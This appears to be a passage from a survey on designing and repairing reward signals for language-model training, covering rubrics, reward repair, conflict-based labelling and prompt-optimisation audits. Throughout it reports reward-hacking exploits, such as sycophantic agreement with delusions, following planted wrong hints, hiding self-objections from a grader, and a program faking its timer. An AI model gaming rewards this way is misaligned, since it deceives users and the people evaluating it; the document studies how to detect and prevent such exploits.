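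A critic trained to separate expert solutions from student ones may also learn to recognise style. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) instead trained the critic to separate good solutions from bad ones. Student solutions that reached the expert's final answer counted as good. Student solutions that didn't counted as bad, as did expert solutions with errors inserted by the team. Both groups contained student and expert text, so style no longer distinguished them.

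This critic leaves the student more room to improve on the expert, because a shorter or clearer solution still counts as good if it reaches the same answer. But it cannot reward the student for being right where the expert is wrong. The trained models beat fine-tuning in seven of nine settings, though the team chose the best of three versions for each setting. On school mathematics, one model scored 85.8% when the critic judged only complete solutions, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning. The same model scored only 38.4% when the critic judged every token.

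### Rubrics written from references

Developers can write down what makes the reference good and score answers on those criteria instead of comparing them with the reference. Suppose a rubric for the beach post gives 5 points for including the man's questions, 3 for making clear that this is his first date ever, and 2 for saying that he is nervous. His own summary scores 0.7 of the maximum because its misleading opening loses the 3 points for the first date. The clearer summary scores 1, and one that replaces his questions with details of the festival scores at most 0.5. A summary can therefore score higher than the reference, but not by dropping his questions.

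*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) argues that when many different outputs are acceptable, criteria drawn from one reference tend to be either too generic to be useful or so specific that they penalise equally good alternatives. For tasks such as showing how clothes would look on a person, it proposes counting errors instead.

The rubric-writing prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires the model to confirm that the reference, when a trustworthy one exists, meets every essential criterion. This catches criteria that would fail a correct answer, but it can also remove criteria that reward improving on the reference. In the beach example, the man's summary fails the criterion about his first date, so that criterion could not be essential.

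Rubrics seem to be better when they are written with a reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models trained on such rubrics consistently did better on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than models trained on rubrics written without a reference. *ARES* (2026) compared question-specific rubrics with a judge that scored similarity to the reference answer. The similarity reward gave the highest score on HealthBench, 50.13, but the lowest average across all benchmarks. It probably does well on HealthBench because the benchmark's graders reward answers that cover the same content as a standard answer.

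Those experiments measured performance, and a rubric can raise performance without being harder to exploit. A fair test would train the same model on both kinds of rubric and count the criteria for which the training judge gives false credit, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for a single set of rubrics. A reference should help prevent omissions from a rubric, because it reminds the writer what matters, but it can't help much when the judge credits a claim the answer never made.

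Like retrained critics, rubrics can also adapt to the student. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a teacher's written answers to give feedback on the student's current answers, without access to the teacher's probabilities.

### Repairing the reward with new comparisons

When a reward has already led to an exploit, developers may not have to discard it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designers' reward and learns a correction g:

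repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The method first trains a policy on the current reward. People then compare this policy's behaviour with that of a safe reference policy, and the method fits the correction to their choices. The cycle repeats with the repaired reward. The comparisons direct people's attention to what the optimised policy has learned to do, which is where an exploit will show up.

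More than one correction to the proxy reward can fit the same comparison. Suppose the proxy reward gives 10 to cars that block an on-ramp and 6 to the reference policy's ordinary driving, but people prefer the ordinary driving. The method could raise the ordinary driving by 5 or lower the blocking by 5. Suppose also that a third style of driving, which merges smoothly, scores 8 and is truly the best. The trained cars will copy the reference if the correction raises ordinary driving to 11, but they will learn to merge smoothly if it lowers blocking to 5.

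The loss therefore favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour. It penalises any correction to the preferred behaviour's reward, and any correction where the proxy reward already matched people's preferences. Both penalties fade over time, in case the proxy reward's mistake was to undervalue something good.

The paper proves that the repaired reward eventually leads to a policy at least as good as the reference, so exploitation in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense disappears. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and people who never misjudge which behaviour was closer to the best possible. It does not guarantee improvement over the reference, but in experiments in traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering environments, the repaired reward produced policies that beat the reference every time. The method also matched or beat every alternative, including penalties on the situations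 a policy visits. Even a random reference policy worked, because the reference only has to provide a useful contrast.

These results are less certain to hold with human judges, because a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, and it compared whole episodes, which last 5,760 steps in the glucose task. In that task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.

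### Labels where the reward and the base model disagree

People can't check every answer, so developers need to choose which ones to show them. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) choose answers on which the reward model and the model before reinforcement learning disagree. They take several answers to one prompt and compute, for each,

conflict = | z(reward) − z(log-probability) |

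where z is the number of standard deviations above the average for that prompt. An answer whose reward is 2 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 1 below has a conflict of 3. If both are 2 above average, the conflict is zero.

An unlikely answer with a high reward may be an exploit, or it may be better than the model's usual work. A KL penalty discourages both. With this method, a person looks at the answer and decides which it is, so a good answer can keep its reward. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave a high score to an answer that helped a company hide its disposal of toxic chemicals, a kind of harm that neither model had seen in training.

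The team retrained the reward model on labels for the high-conflict answers, then trained the policy again. For comparison, it labelled the same number of randomly chosen answers:

| | No new labels | Random answers | High-conflict answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | −2.32 | 1.03 | 3.36 |
| Harmfulness (lower is better) | 3.92 | −0.64 | −2.90 |

Stricter thresholds for conflict reduced the number of labels and usually improved results. The labels came from stronger models instead of people. The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the outcome, which would favour the method, but results were similar with labels from GPT-4o.

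The method can miss two kinds of exploit. If the base model already favours padding and the reward model overrates it, the two models agree and nobody checks the answers. The answers also come from the base model, so the sample will rarely include an exploit that the base model almost never produces. Comparing the reference with the optimised policy, as reward repair does, catches such an exploit once training has made it common.

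### Auditing a reward before training

Finding an exploit before a long training run would save compute. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this for rubrics by simulating how a model might exploit one, then repairing it to detect the faults in the simulated answers. Methods that update a rubric during training can react only to what the student has already done.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) audits a reward by optimising a model's prompt instead of its parameters. One model attempts a task using the prompt. A second model reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the prompt to increase the reward. After many rounds, the prompt describes in ordinary language what behaviour earns a high reward.

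They tried this on three rewards with known flaws:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward followed the hint.
- The reward favoured agreeing with a delusional belief, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI.
- The model had to connect two words through familiar phrases, then list every possible objection to its own links. The grader read the objections too, so the model earned more by leaving them out.

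Prompts that led to frequent exploitation usually stated the trick openly. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. Developers who can read the trick can fix the reward, for example by removing the model's comments before passing the word links to the grader.

When they can't fix it, for example because it reflects the preferences of real users, they can delete the offending lines from the prompt and keep the rest. In the experiments, the researchers told another model which exploit to look for, and that model deleted the lines. The proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and exploitation became rarer. Real improvements remain after this kind of edit because the useful instructions are still in the prompt.

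An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence. In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so training may find exploits that the audit misses. The models rewriting the prompts also tended not to suggest cheating until the researchers asked them to. Finally, an optimised prompt can leave out behaviour that the model shows without being told. In an early version of the word task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions, so the optimised prompts didn't need to discourage self-criticism.

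Biddulph and Carroll got higher rewards in some cases by showing the rewriting model answers from a model already trained on the same reward. This requires a training run first, but developers could do a short one, see what the model learned, and fix the reward before the long one. Reinforcement learning took 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as optimising a prompt. All three exploits were simple enough to carry out without step-by-step reasoning, so it is unclear how well the audit would expose a complicated one, such as a program that makes its timer record a false time.
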